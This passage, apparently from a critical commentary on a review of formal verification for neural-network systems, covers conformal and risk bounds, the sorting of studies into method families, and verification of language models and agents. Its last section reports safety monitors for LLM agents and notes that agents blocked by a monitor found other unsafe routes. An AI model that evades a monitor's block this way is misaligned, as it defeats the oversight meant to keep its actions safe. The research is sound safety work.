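That 90% is an average over all the samples engineers might have drawn, so the threshold from one particular sample may cover less. A stronger, two-level guarantee gives the confidence that the threshold from this sample covers at least 1 − ε of new scores. The confidence is 1 − F(1 − ε), where F is the cumulative beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. The table compares the bounds for 1,000 sampled costs and a target of 90%.

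| Method | Cost used as the bound, counted from the lowest | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate | 900th | None |
| Conformal prediction, basic rule | 901st | 90% coverage on average over samples |
| Conformal prediction, two-level | About the 916th | 95% confidence for this one bound |
| DKW inequality | 943rd | 95% confidence for all quantiles at once |
| Cleaveland and colleagues' formula | 995th | 95% confidence for all quantiles and sample sizes at once |

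If engineers want only a bound on the 90% VaR and have fixed the number of runs, the two-level rule is clearly the best of these.

Conformal prediction can also replace a proof when a network is too large for exact methods. NNV3's probabilistic mode uses it to bound the errors of a simpler model that imitates the network. Tumlin and colleagues needed 9,230 held-out inputs per property to get 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence. By the beta formula, this is the smallest sample for which the second-largest error is a high enough threshold to guarantee those levels.

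Hashemi and colleagues apply the idea to networks that label every pixel of an image. Separate guarantees for each pixel don't give a useful guarantee for the whole image, because the permitted error probabilities add up. With 1,000 pixels at 99.9% each, the guaranteed probability that all are correct is zero. A joint guarantee for the whole output avoids this problem. Earlier work trained a small network to imitate the original, but this was hard with large inputs, and computing the small network's output set ran out of time or memory. Hashemi and colleagues replace the small network with a "clipping block" at the end of the original network, which uses a convex shape around sampled outputs. The block needs no extra training and allows changes to the whole image.

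The enlarged set in NNV3 is an ordinary star set, so the same routine checks it and returns the same "unsatisfiable" as a sound analysis, but here the result can allow violations on a small fraction of inputs. For the two-neuron network, the property N(x) ≤ 0.4999 fails only for inputs within 0.0001 of 0.5, which is 0.01% of the range. The property therefore holds for at least 99.9% of random inputs, but a complete verifier would refute it.

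Ladner and colleagues report that two entries in the 2026 verification competition, NNV (fifth) and its Python successor n2v (eighth), include conformal methods. NNV's developers state that its conformal method provides only probabilistic guarantees, but the competition's scoring doesn't distinguish the method's answers from proofs, which matters when comparing tools.

### Changed conditions and tail risk in robotics

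All these guarantees can fail if conditions change after sampling, for instance if the robot's floor becomes wet. One remedy is to set a stricter threshold in advance. If the change alters the probability of any event by at most 0.05, a threshold that covers 95% of the old runs still covers at least 90% of the new ones. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) builds this robust form of conformal prediction into reachability analysis and reduces the amount of data needed for the stricter guarantee. Engineers still have to decide how large a change to allow for, which they can't determine from the old data.

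It may also help to use statistics only for the part of the system that nobody can model. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines conformal prediction with symbolic verification. For a robot with a camera, for example, sampled data could bound the error in the measured distance to the wall, perhaps more tightly near the wall than far away. A reachability tool could then analyse the robot's motion for every error within those bounds.

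In robotics, tail risk also guides planning. Akella and colleagues describe a rescue robot in a collapsed building. Planning for the worst case may leave it with no acceptable route through the rubble, while planning for the average case may lead it to take a route that ends the mission. Planning with a limit on CVaR is a middle course between these approaches. They also describe a stricter measure, entropic value-at-risk, which is never lower than the CVaR. For the robot's ten runs at β = 0.8, it is about 0.2, compared with a CVaR of 0.1.

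CVaR also offers some protection against changed conditions. It equals the highest average cost under a set of alternative distributions. At β = 0.9, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as before. If the 90% CVaR is negative, runs therefore remain safe on average even if the bad ones become ten times as frequent, although individual runs may still fail.

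Some recent work uses robustness scores without any such bound. Sakano and colleagues, for example, took the lowest score from 100 runs of their *Mario Kart* driver as a measure of its worst case, and deliberately left the search for rare failures to other methods. The lowest score from 100 independent runs does support a modest guarantee that, with 95% confidence, at least 97% of further runs under the same conditions will score no lower.

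## How to decide which family a study belongs to

Newcomb and Ochoa put each of their 46 studies in only one family. They acknowledge that some fit several, and they placed each of these in the "most applicable" one. They explain this choice only for two studies that use a shield. Both appear under model checking because shielding was not their primary formal technique.

"Most applicable" and "primary" leave the choice of family to the judgement of whoever sorts the papers. The review gives no steps for choosing, no order of priority among the families, and no figure for how often two readers would agree. This hardly matters for most studies. For example, any reader would put a paper that passes star sets through a network under reachability. It matters more for families with only one study, because moving a single paper can double or empty them.

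### Why a study can fit several families

Reachability, SMT solving, integer programming and model checking are kinds of computation. Runtime verification, shielding and control barrier functions describe what a safety component does while the system operates. Risk verification is defined by its guarantee, a bound on the worst runs that holds with a stated confidence. A study can therefore fit up to three families, one for its computation, one for its safety component and one for its guarantee.

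An engineer working on the robot that approaches a wall could limit its speed with a control barrier function, use an SMT solver to check that the function is valid, and use simulations to bound the worst runs. Each step belongs to a different family, although all three are part of one project. Some studies in the review also combine families. Cheng's monitor observes neuron values while the network operates, but it is built using reachability analysis. The flight-tested system by Cofer and colleagues combines a run-time monitor with theorem proving and SMT solving.

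Some family names make studies harder to classify. "SMT-based verification and abstraction/refinement" combines a type of solver with a strategy that works with many solvers. A barrier function is a mathematical object that engineers can use either to filter actions during operation or to prove in advance that a fixed controller is safe.

### Abstraction and refinement without an SMT solver

DeepAbstract and ARENA are two tools that use abstraction or refinement, yet the review places both under reachability.

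Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, shrink a network before verifying it. They run a set of inputs through the network, record each neuron's values, and group neurons that behave alike. They keep one neuron from each group and give it the outgoing weights of the others. They then verify the smaller network with DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron with linear expressions, much as CROWN does. They widen these bounds to allow for the merging, so that the proof also covers the original network. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) also merges neurons, but it uses Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, to verify the smaller network.

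A proof for a network with merged neurons carries over to the original network only if the widened bounds are tight enough. On a network with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly alone proved 197 of 200 images robust in 48 minutes. Ashok and colleagues merged away about 15% of the neurons and obtained 195 proofs for the original network in 36 minutes. With 19% merged away, DeepPoly still proved 196 images robust for the smaller network, but the widened bounds were too loose for any of these proofs to carry over.

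*ARENA*, by Zhong, Ta and Khoo, is inspired by counterexample-guided refinement, but it refines the bounds and leaves the network at its full size. The tool assumes that the property fails, adds this assumption to the linear constraints that describe the network, and uses linear programs to narrow the range of each unstable neuron. It then reruns DeepPoly within the narrower ranges. If the new bounds contradict the assumption, no violation exists.

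In the two-neuron network, for example, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75, which is too high to prove N(x) ≤ 0.6. If we assume the output exceeds 0.6, the triangle's inequalities allow only values of x between 0.2 and 0.6. In that range the first ReLU is always on, so its output is exactly x, and the bound on the network's output falls to 0.5. This contradicts the assumption, so the property holds.

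The review's placement of both tools is reasonable, because they prove properties by bounding sets of values and don't use an SMT solver. But the family names are misleading, since a reader looking for abstraction refinement would look in the SMT family and miss both tools. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) also shrinks the network by over-approximation, as a layer on top of other verifiers. If the verifier underneath can change, abstraction alone can't determine the family.

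### A barrier certificate under integer programming

The placement of *Safe DNN-type Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is the hardest to defend. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues use a barrier certificate to prove that a trained controller is safe, describe the verification as polynomial optimisation, and report experiments on systems with up to 12 dimensions.

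The review's definition of integer programming requires integer variables. Its summary of Zhao and colleagues mentions linear programming solvers and sum-of-squares optimisation, but no integer variables. The linear programs probably explain why the study is in that family, but by that standard ARENA would belong there too.

A study that uses a barrier certificate does not belong in the control barrier function family, because the certificate covers one fixed controller and the review defines that family by a condition on the available actions.

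A barrier certificate also doesn't determine which computation a study uses. *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems* finds certificates by solving bilinear matrix inequalities, which are related to the semidefinite programs used in sum-of-squares methods but harder to solve. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) trains a second neural network as the certificate, checks it with an interval-based SMT solver, and lists trying other verification tools as future work. So "barrier certificate" describes the form of the proof, and at least three kinds of solver can help find or check one.

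### Two engines, or one question for several engines

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022), which the review places under reachability, combines two verification methods to check whether the outputs of a network and its low-precision copy ever differ by more than a given limit. It first uses reachability analysis to track the difference between the two networks layer by layer. If this doesn't prove that the difference stays within the limit, a mixed-integer program decides the question exactly. The program runs faster because it uses the ranges from the reachability analysis as extra constraints.

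Suppose a chip rounds each hidden node's output in the two-neuron network to the nearest 0.25. Each rounding error is at most 0.125, and the second node's error counts double, so bounding the errors separately allows a total of 0.375. But when both nodes are on, their values differ by exactly 0.5, so they have the same rounding error and the total is at most 0.125. Separate bounds can prove a limit of 0.4 but not 0.2, so the 0.2 limit would go on to the integer program.

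QEBVerif could reasonably go in either family. Its reachability analysis settles many cases quickly and is much of what is new in the paper. Its integer program settles the remaining cases, which makes the method complete.

Bounded model checking causes the opposite difficulty, because it is one question that several engines can answer. For the continuous robot, a collision check over two steps needs only these constraints, where d₀, d₁ and d₂ are successive gaps:

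- 2 ≤ d₀ ≤ 3
- d₁ = d₀ − 0.5·ReLU(d₀ − 1)
- d₂ = d₁ − 0.5·ReLU(d₁ − 1)
- d₁ < 0.5 or d₂ < 0.5

An SMT solver can show that no gaps satisfy all the constraints. An integer program can show the same thing, using one binary variable for each ReLU and one for the "or". A reachability tool would compute the possible values of d₁ and d₂ and compare them with 0.5.

Studies that use bounded model checking therefore appear in two families. *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions* (Moradkhani, Fibich and Fränzle, 2023) uses it with an SMT solver and is in the SMT family. *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (Nenchev, 2025) is in the model-checking family. It examines whether cruise-control software remains safe in vehicles with different sensors, actuators and computers. Nenchev derives a model and a set of safe states for each vehicle, then checks both a conventional and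 a neural controller. Each vehicle configuration takes minutes to check.

Work outside the review extends the overlap to a third family. Hosseini and Lomuscio verify time-limited properties of an agent with a recurrent network using mixed-integer programming. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti use bounded model checking to turn temporal-logic questions about several agents with memory into constraint-solving problems. Their method can also handle some properties with no time limit.

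A single method can mix these ingredients even more thoroughly. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* merges states that agree on a list of yes-or-no facts, such as "the gap is below 1 metre", and looks for unsafe paths through the merged states. A path may be spurious because the network would never choose one of its actions. SMT calls can determine exactly whether a path is spurious, and if it is, the method adds facts to the list to rule it out. The study fits "model checking" for its search through states, "abstraction refinement" for its repeated addition of facts and "SMT" for its solver.

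### Monitors that change actions

The review classifies the study by Hunt and colleagues as runtime verification. Their monitor fits that definition because it comes from a formal specification and checks the system as it runs. It also fits the review's definition of a shield because it replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The review doesn't specify which definition takes priority.

Researchers working on either kind of method treat the two as related. Hunt and colleagues classify their own method as "formally constrained reinforcement learning" and cite the shielding work by Alshiekh and colleagues as an earlier example. In their survey, Könighofer and colleagues distinguish monitoring, which observes a system's behaviour, from runtime enforcement, which also corrects it. They count shields, control barrier functions and the verified monitors of Fulton and Platzer as enforcement. Hunt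 and colleagues build on those monitors.

When a monitor only observes, the system's operators need a person or another program to respond to what it detects. An enforcer intervenes directly, so a fault in it can make the system do the wrong thing.

The word "primary" is ambiguous for the two shield-using studies under model checking. In the 2023 study by Adelt and colleagues, a shield restricts the agent to actions that a theorem prover has shown to be safe. Statistical model checking helps to train the agent and estimates how often it meets its requirements. Statistical model checking may be primary in the sense that it receives the most attention, but the safety proof applies only if the shield is in place. Without this method, the agent would still be safe, but its performance would be uncertain.

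The other study, by El Mqirmi and colleagues, is harder to classify. Its title, *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (2021), supports the review's choice of model checking. That choice is right if the checked policies are safe by themselves, but the study has more in common with shielding if the agents stay safe only because a shield holds them to those policies. The review's summary fits both readings.

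### A procedure with three questions

Asking questions in a fixed order would make such decisions easier to repeat. The following procedure is a proposal and doesn't come from the review or any other published classification.

1. Would the guarantee lapse if someone switched off a component that runs alongside the system? If so, and the component only observes, the study belongs to runtime verification. If the component changes actions, the study belongs to control barrier functions when the component limits how fast a safety margin may shrink, and to shielding otherwise.
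2. If the method works entirely in advance, does its guarantee rest on sampled runs or inputs? If so, the study belongs with risk verification, in a family that would need a broader name, such as "statistical guarantees".
3. If not, which engine decides the cases that the other parts of the method leave open? Sets of values point to reachability, a logic solver to SMT, integer variables to integer programming, and the exploration of a system's states to model checking.

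The order reflects what a user of the system most needs to know. Someone has to keep a run-time component working for as long as the system operates. A guarantee based on samples allows exceptions that a full proof rules out. The engine mostly affects the size of network the method can handle and its running time, which matter more to researchers than to operators.

The table applies the procedure to the disputed studies and to a few that test its limits.

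| Study | Family in the review | What decides the question | Family by the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashok and colleagues (DeepAbstract) | Reachability | DeepPoly's bounds | Reachability |
| Zhong and colleagues (ARENA) | Reachability | Bounds tightened by linear programs | Reachability |
| Zhang and colleagues (QEBVerif) | Reachability | An integer program settles the open cases | Integer programming |
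| Parameshwaran and Wang | Reachability | α,β-CROWN | Unclear |
| Moradkhani and colleagues | SMT | An SMT solver | SMT |
| Zhao and colleagues | Integer programming | Polynomial optimisation | None of the eight |
| Nenchev | Model checking | A bounded search, whose engine could be a logic solver | Unclear |
| El Mqirmi and colleagues | Model checking | Whether the policies are safe without a shield | Unclear |
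| Liang and colleagues | Model checking | Polyhedra for some properties, samples for others | Unclear |
| Gros and colleagues | Model checking | Sampled runs | Statistical guarantees |
| Khmelnitsky and colleagues | Model checking | Sampled sequences | Statistical guarantees |
| Adelt and colleagues (2023) | Model checking | A shield restricts the agent | Shielding |
| Adelt and colleagues (2021) | Runtime verification | Monitors hold the agent to a contract | Shielding |
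| Hunt and colleagues | Runtime verification | A monitor replaces unsafe actions | Shielding |
| Cofer and colleagues (2022) | Runtime verification | A selector can choose the backup route | Shielding |
| Tan and colleagues | Control barrier functions | A filter changes actions | Control barrier functions |

The procedure moves eight of the 46 studies to a different family, keeps 34 where they were, and leaves the family of the other four unclear. It mainly affects the methods that work at run time. Shielding grows from one study to five, while runtime verification shrinks from seven to four. Three of the four studies left in runtime verification only observe the network. The fourth, by Guissouma and colleagues, also uses the observations to decide when to install a new network.

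The most debatable choice is grouping statistical model checking with risk verification. The study by Gros and colleagues produces an estimate with a stated error, like the bounds of risk verification, while an exact model checker gives the true probability for its model. Most readers would still look for the study under model checking, because the term is in its title. The procedure classifies studies first by the strength of their guarantee, so it separates some that share a name and a research community.

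The review and the procedure agree more than the list of disputes suggests. If the four unclear studies stay in their present families, the two agree on 38 of 46 studies, or 83%. Some of that agreement could arise by chance, because large families overlap even when people sort at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two readers, corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed share of agreement and c is the share expected by chance, given how many studies each reader puts in each family. Here p is 0.83 and c is 0.17, so κ is about 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even so high a score is compatible with a fivefold difference in the size of the shielding family. If two readers had classified the review's studies independently, agreement within each small family would be as important as the overall figure.

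### Cases that the procedure can't settle

The verifier α,β-CROWN doesn't fit any of the eight families well. It combines reachability-style bounds with branch and bound, and Ladner and colleagues report that it can use a mixed-integer program for smaller networks. The engine that decides the hard cases can therefore change with the size of the network. Parameshwaran and Wang used this tool, so their study could change families if they applied the same method to a smaller controller.

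The software a tool depends on doesn't show which family a study belongs to either. Gurobi, a commercial solver, handles both linear and integer programs, so using it doesn't show that a tool relies on integer variables. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both need a Gurobi licence for at least some benchmarks. QEBVerif also uses Gurobi, as do both of the quantized-network studies that the review places under integer programming.

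A new family for branch and bound would hide the differences that the SMT and integer-programming families were meant to show. It would fit α,β-CROWN, but it would also include Reluplex, NeuralSAT and the mixed-integer solvers, because they all search by branch and bound.

In some proofs, no single engine decides the result. Zhou and Tripakis use a neural network verifier for one half of their safety proof and an SMT solver for the other, and the proof fails if either half fails. The review reasonably classifies the study under SMT, but the third question doesn't justify that choice, because neither engine settles cases that the other left open.

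The procedure can also miss a weakness by stopping before the question that would reveal it. Tan and colleagues' filter changes actions, so their study goes to control barrier functions at the first question. The procedure never reaches the second question, which would reveal that their evidence for the barrier function's validity comes from sampled states. If an engineer used the same function as a certificate without a filter, the procedure would place it with the statistical guarantees.

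DeepAbstract raises a similar doubt. Ashok and colleagues call their transfer of proofs sound, but they measure the difference between merged neurons only on a finite set of inputs, and the neurons could differ more on other inputs. A reader who considers this a gap in the proof would answer "yes" to the second question and move the study out of reachability.

### Criteria for a good taxonomy

Researchers in other fields have proposed tests for classifications. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive options, so that every object has exactly one option in each dimension. It adds that a useful taxonomy is concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

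Treated as a single dimension, the eight families overlap, so the review needs a "most applicable" rule. The barrier-certificate study suggests that they aren't exhaustive either. But the list is concise, and a reviewer can easily add a ninth family when a new kind of study appears. Some headings are more informative than others. A reader can learn a good deal about a correctly placed study from the heading "integer programming", but can't even tell from "runtime verification" whether the monitor can intervene.

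The definition also suggests that recording the answers to all the questions would be a better remedy than ordering the questions more strictly. Each study would get one label for its role at run time, another for its guarantee and a third for its engine. Hunt and colleagues' method would be labelled "changes actions, full proof, theorem prover", and Gros and colleagues' would be labelled "works in advance, statistical, simulation". The labels for Tan and colleagues' method would show both its filter and its reliance on samples. Methods such as QEBVerif would still need a label for combined engines.

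Such labels are less convenient for organising a survey. Three roles, two kinds of guarantee and six engines give 36 combinations, many of them empty, and each study still needs a place in the text. A review could keep its eight headings for the discussion and put the labels in a table of studies.

Like many classifications, the review leaves its sorting rule vague. Usman and colleagues (2017) examined 270 classifications for *Taxonomies in software engineering* and found that designers usually don't describe their classification procedure well. They recommend that designers state the procedure and validate the result. The three-question procedure is stated but not yet validated, since no independent readers have tried it on the 46 studies.

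## Other ways to classify the field, and what the eight families leave out

Other surveys divide the field differently, mostly because they are written for different readers. Someone who wants to build a verifier needs to understand how the algorithms relate to each other, which is of little interest to someone approving an aircraft.

### Surveys that sort by algorithm

In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) classify sound verifiers by whether they use reachability analysis, optimization, search or a combination of these. α,β-CROWN, which fits none of the eight families well, fits here as a combination of reachability-style bounds and search. The survey also provides versions of the algorithms written for teaching and compares them on a common set of problems. It suits a reader who wants to build or choose a network verifier, but it leaves out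 shields and monitors because it covers only properties that relate a network's inputs to its outputs.

Urban and Miné sort most methods for trained networks into SMT, optimization and abstract interpretation. The last is a general theory of sound approximation and covers most of what the review calls reachability. Their survey also includes two older kinds of learned model, decision-tree ensembles and support vector machines, and methods that target training and data preparation. A guarantee about training data doesn't clearly fit any of the eight families.

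Meng and colleagues classify 39 works on three axes: the property, the form into which the method translates the problem, and the reasoning strategy. Each study gets a label on every axis, so they don't need a "most applicable" rule. But their survey covers only the robustness of plain feed-forward networks with three activation functions, and it assumes full access to the weights.

### Surveys that sort by purpose

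*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) sorts 217 papers, mainly relevant to transport, under robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning and direct certification. Formal verification shares the verification heading with testing. This is a useful reminder that a proof alone does not settle whether a system may operate.

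Manganaris and colleagues divide work on robots into policy learning, where a formal specification shapes the training, and policy verification, where the specification is used to check the result. Newcomb and Ochoa found that nearly all the studies they reviewed apply formal methods after training, so the policy learning category would be almost empty if those studies were classified this way.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) treats shields, control barrier functions and reachability-based filters as one kind of method. A safety filter has a fallback policy and a monitor, like the Simplex architecture, plus a rule for intervening. For the robot with limited brakes, the filter can brake fully only when the braking margin reaches zero, or it can restrict the robot gradually as the margin shrinks, as a barrier function does. Both rules give the same safety guarantee, so the choice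 mainly affects how smoothly the robot drives. By the decision procedure proposed earlier, six of the review's 46 studies use such a filter, and the review spreads them over four families.

Farrell and colleagues discuss how engineers choose techniques for autonomous systems, and their case studies show that one project often needs several. One team working on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes verified the networks that interpret the sonar images, analysed parts of the closed loop, and used reachability analysis during operation to allow for uncertainty about the surroundings. Another team combined formal verification with simulation-based testing for a robot that hands table legs to a person.

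Two studies illustrate how much the schemes differ. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) compute the lowest and highest value that a function of a network's outputs can take. Their method is a nested optimization that relies on a limit on the network's slope, although the title calls it reachability analysis. Hunt and colleagues use a proved monitor to replace a learning agent's unsafe actions. The placements below are inferred from each scheme's categories, except for the review's own label for Hunt and colleagues.

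| Classification | Ruan and colleagues | Hunt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Reachability | Runtime verification |
| Liu and colleagues | Optimization | None |
| Urban and Miné | Optimization | No clear place |
| Meng and colleagues | Robustness, as an optimization problem | None |
| Tambon and colleagues | Formal verification | Safe reinforcement learning |
| Manganaris and colleagues | Policy verification, if the network is a policy | Policy learning |
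| Hsu, Hu and Fisac | None | Safety filter |

The eight-family scheme is one of the few that can classify both studies. This breadth is an advantage, but the scheme leaves out several established methods.

### Theorem proving

"Theorem proving" was one of the review's search terms, and at least four of the 46 studies use it, but it is not one of the eight families. Urban and Miné describe two main forms. In deductive verification, a tool turns a program and its specification into logical conditions, which a solver tries to prove. In one avionics project, solvers proved 95% of these conditions automatically, and engineers helped with the rest. In the second form, a person guides the proof using a proof assistant, and a small trusted program checks every step. This takes much more work, but the logic is far more expressive.

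A theorem can cover infinitely many networks. For any a > 0, the function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − a) never exceeds a. If x is at most a, the first term is at most a and the second is zero. If x is larger than a, the result is 2a − x, which is less than a. The two-neuron network is the case a = 0.5. An ordinary network verifier would need a separate run for each value of a.

This argument works because the network has a pattern that a person can recognise. Networks with thousands of trained weights rarely have one, so researchers tend to prove theorems about the parts around the network, such as Hunt and colleagues' monitor. The review then classifies the study by the monitor rather than by its use of a theorem prover.

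### Certified training

Certified training bounds the network's output over a region around each training example and reduces the worst error that the bound allows, whereas ordinary training reduces the error on the example itself. Interval bounds are popular for certified training because they take little computation.

For the two-neuron network, the interval bound is 1, too high to prove N(x) ≤ 0.6. The bound equals the first node's output weight, so training could lower that weight from 1 to 0.6, and the bound would then be low enough to prove the property. But the network would also output 0.3 instead of 0.5 at x = 0.5, which would make it less accurate if 0.5 was the right answer there.

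Training can also improve a bound without making the network more robust. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examines recurrent networks that classify film reviews. In some architectures, a slow memory cell accumulates almost nothing over a text of training length, so its bound looks small, but the cell can reach its full range over a much longer text. Training that penalises only the bound on short texts can therefore reduce the penalty by slowing cells down.

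The remedy is to compute the bound for text of any length. The paper also tries capping how slow a cell may be. With both, one small type of model classified 83.7% of reviews correctly. For 72.2%, synonym substitutions provably could not change the answer, however often a given neutral passage was repeated before the review. But these models no longer retained any detectable evidence of the review after 4,096 neutral words.

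Certified training spans more than one of the eight families. Set-based methods, for example, can train a network and verify it in the same computation. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) does this with zonotopes. "Reachability" and "barrier functions" would each describe part of that work, but neither label covers the training.

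### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier into a vote. A program adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has probability p, which is above one half. Then no change to the input smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and R is an ordinary straight-line distance. The proof considers the most fragile classifier that could have produced the same p. This turns out to be one with a flat boundary at exactly the distance R, so every other classifier is at least as stable. Nothing in the argument depends on the network's size or structure.

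For example, the two-neuron network can label each input by whether N(x) is above 0.4, which is true for x between 0.4 and 0.6. At x = 0.5, with σ = 0.1, about 68% of noisy copies get the label "above", so R is about 0.048. The result of the vote would stay the same for changes in x of up to about 0.093, but the formula gives a smaller value because it uses only p.

The guarantee covers the vote, not the original network. The system must run the network many times for each decision and estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the largest radius that can be certified at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8σ. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the input harder to recognise.

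Smoothing also shows a weakness in the decision procedure. The guarantee from smoothing holds only while the voting is on, so a reader would classify it as shielding at the first question, even though the voting doesn't check whether an action is safe.

### Lipschitz and semidefinite bounds

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r. A finite set of tests can therefore prove a bound on the output for every input in a range. The two-neuron network's slope is never steeper than 1. Eleven tests from −1 to 1, spaced 0.2 apart, give outputs of at most 0.4. Every input in that range is within 0.1 of a tested one, so the output never exceeds 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 there.

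Finding a small enough L is the hard part. Adding up the absolute weights along each path through the network gives 1 + 2 = 3, an overestimate because it ignores how the two nodes partly cancel. With L = 3, the eleven tests give a bound of only 0.7. A grid of 41 tests would be enough, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ruan and colleagues therefore choose their test points adaptively.

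Semidefinite bounds use the fact that y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0. The equation contains products of variables, which are hard to handle directly. A semidefinite program replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of actual products satisfies.

For the two-neuron network, this basic program gives a bound of 0.75, no better than the triangle relaxation. But products can also relate different neurons. If f₁ and f₂ are the outputs of the hidden nodes, we can add the constraints f₁·(f₂ − x + 0.5) ≥ 0 and f₂·(1 − x) ≥ 0, which hold because their factors are never negative. The bound then drops to 0.5, the exact maximum, without any splitting.

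The matrix needs one row for each input and each ReLU, plus one more. It has 306 rows for an ACAS Xu network, but would have ten billion entries for a network with 100,000 nodes. Both kinds of bound could go under optimization in most surveys that sort by algorithm, but neither uses the integer variables that the review's nearest family requires.

### Language models

The review's only study of a chatbot monitors conversations from the outside. Proofs about the sentence classifiers in the verification competition, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues list as safeNLP, are also limited. They cover the small classifier but not the separate model that first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding.

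Researchers took much of the method for NLP verification from computer vision, as *NLP verification towards a general methodology for certifying robustness* explains, and it fits language less well. A small region around an image contains many other images, but one around a sentence's embedding may contain no other sentence. Listing every alternative sentence is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces (tokens) allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens.

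Work from 2026 concentrates on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose small version has 124 million parameters. *ZonoGPT*, by Duong, Le and Nguyen (2026), works towards a set representation for verifying large GPT models. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* reports that verifiers can now be applied to models the size of GPT-2. It is less clear how much these verifiers prove about such a model.

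*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomial zonotopes to study attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that respond to repeated names. One head provably kept the same main target under tiny changes to the embeddings in all 60 sentences with a repeated name, while the other provably did so in only one. Inspecting the unchanged sentences would not have revealed this difference.

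These first-layer results are fully analytical, but the results for the whole of GPT-2 depend on an error estimated from samples and then doubled for safety. With a smaller safety factor, the method issued two false certificates. Zhang and colleagues call all their certified results sound, which is hard to accept for the ones that depend on this estimate. On a small test model, the sampled error was at most 1.33% of the error they could prove, so using the proved error would make the bounds far looser. At the calibrated sizes, the permitted changes are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest real token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word.

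In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) state that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They work one layer at a time, verifying whether a simpler network that researchers use to explain the layer behaves like it. For each word, they construct a region that contains the embeddings of its synonyms, and they bound the largest difference between the layer and the simpler network over that region. Training the simpler network with verification in mind reduced this bound by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2.

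To cover the whole model, they propose a chain of such proofs, in which the output region of each block must fit inside the input region assumed for the next. The input regions are still too small, by a factor of five in their example layer. The model itself may be part of the problem. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and robustness can't be proved for those cases.

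Other work replaces the language model with something easier to analyse. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates the model by a finite automaton with numerical weights and tests, at a stated confidence level, whether the two produce similar text. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a Markov chain from a GPT-2-type model that plans the steps for making a part. The chain shows how often random sampling would find a correct plan when the single most likely sequence is incorrect. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check explanations of small circuits inside a model, because encoding a model of GPT-2's size directly in SMT is intractable.

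Another kind of guarantee concerns the training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) builds on a method that divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. If 35 of 50 models choose one token and 15 choose another, an attacker must change at least ten votes, and therefore at least ten training examples, to affect the result. Text generation complicates this, because changing one token changes the probabilities of all later ones. The paper therefore also certifies that an attacker can't force a particular harmful output, while allowing harmless changes in wording.

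### Agents that use language models

An agent's plan is much easier to check than the model that produced it. The plan is a sequence of actions, such as calls to other programs, so a monitor or model checker can analyse it regardless of the model's size. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees* (2025) applies the same idea to physical motion. It treats the robot and the language model that steers it as one dynamical system, and uses reachability analysis to keep that system safe.

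*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents. It classifies them by whether they specify, verify or enforce a property, whether the check happens before, during or after the run, and which formal technique they use. Like Könighofer and colleagues, it separates monitors that only report a violation from those that intervene, which would settle the dispute over Hunt and colleagues. Temporal logic is the most common technique, used in 13 studies. Only one study uses probabilistic models, although language models generate text by random sampling.

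The results so far are mixed. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In another study, of agents that carry out transactions for customers, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating, so these figures may change a great deal.

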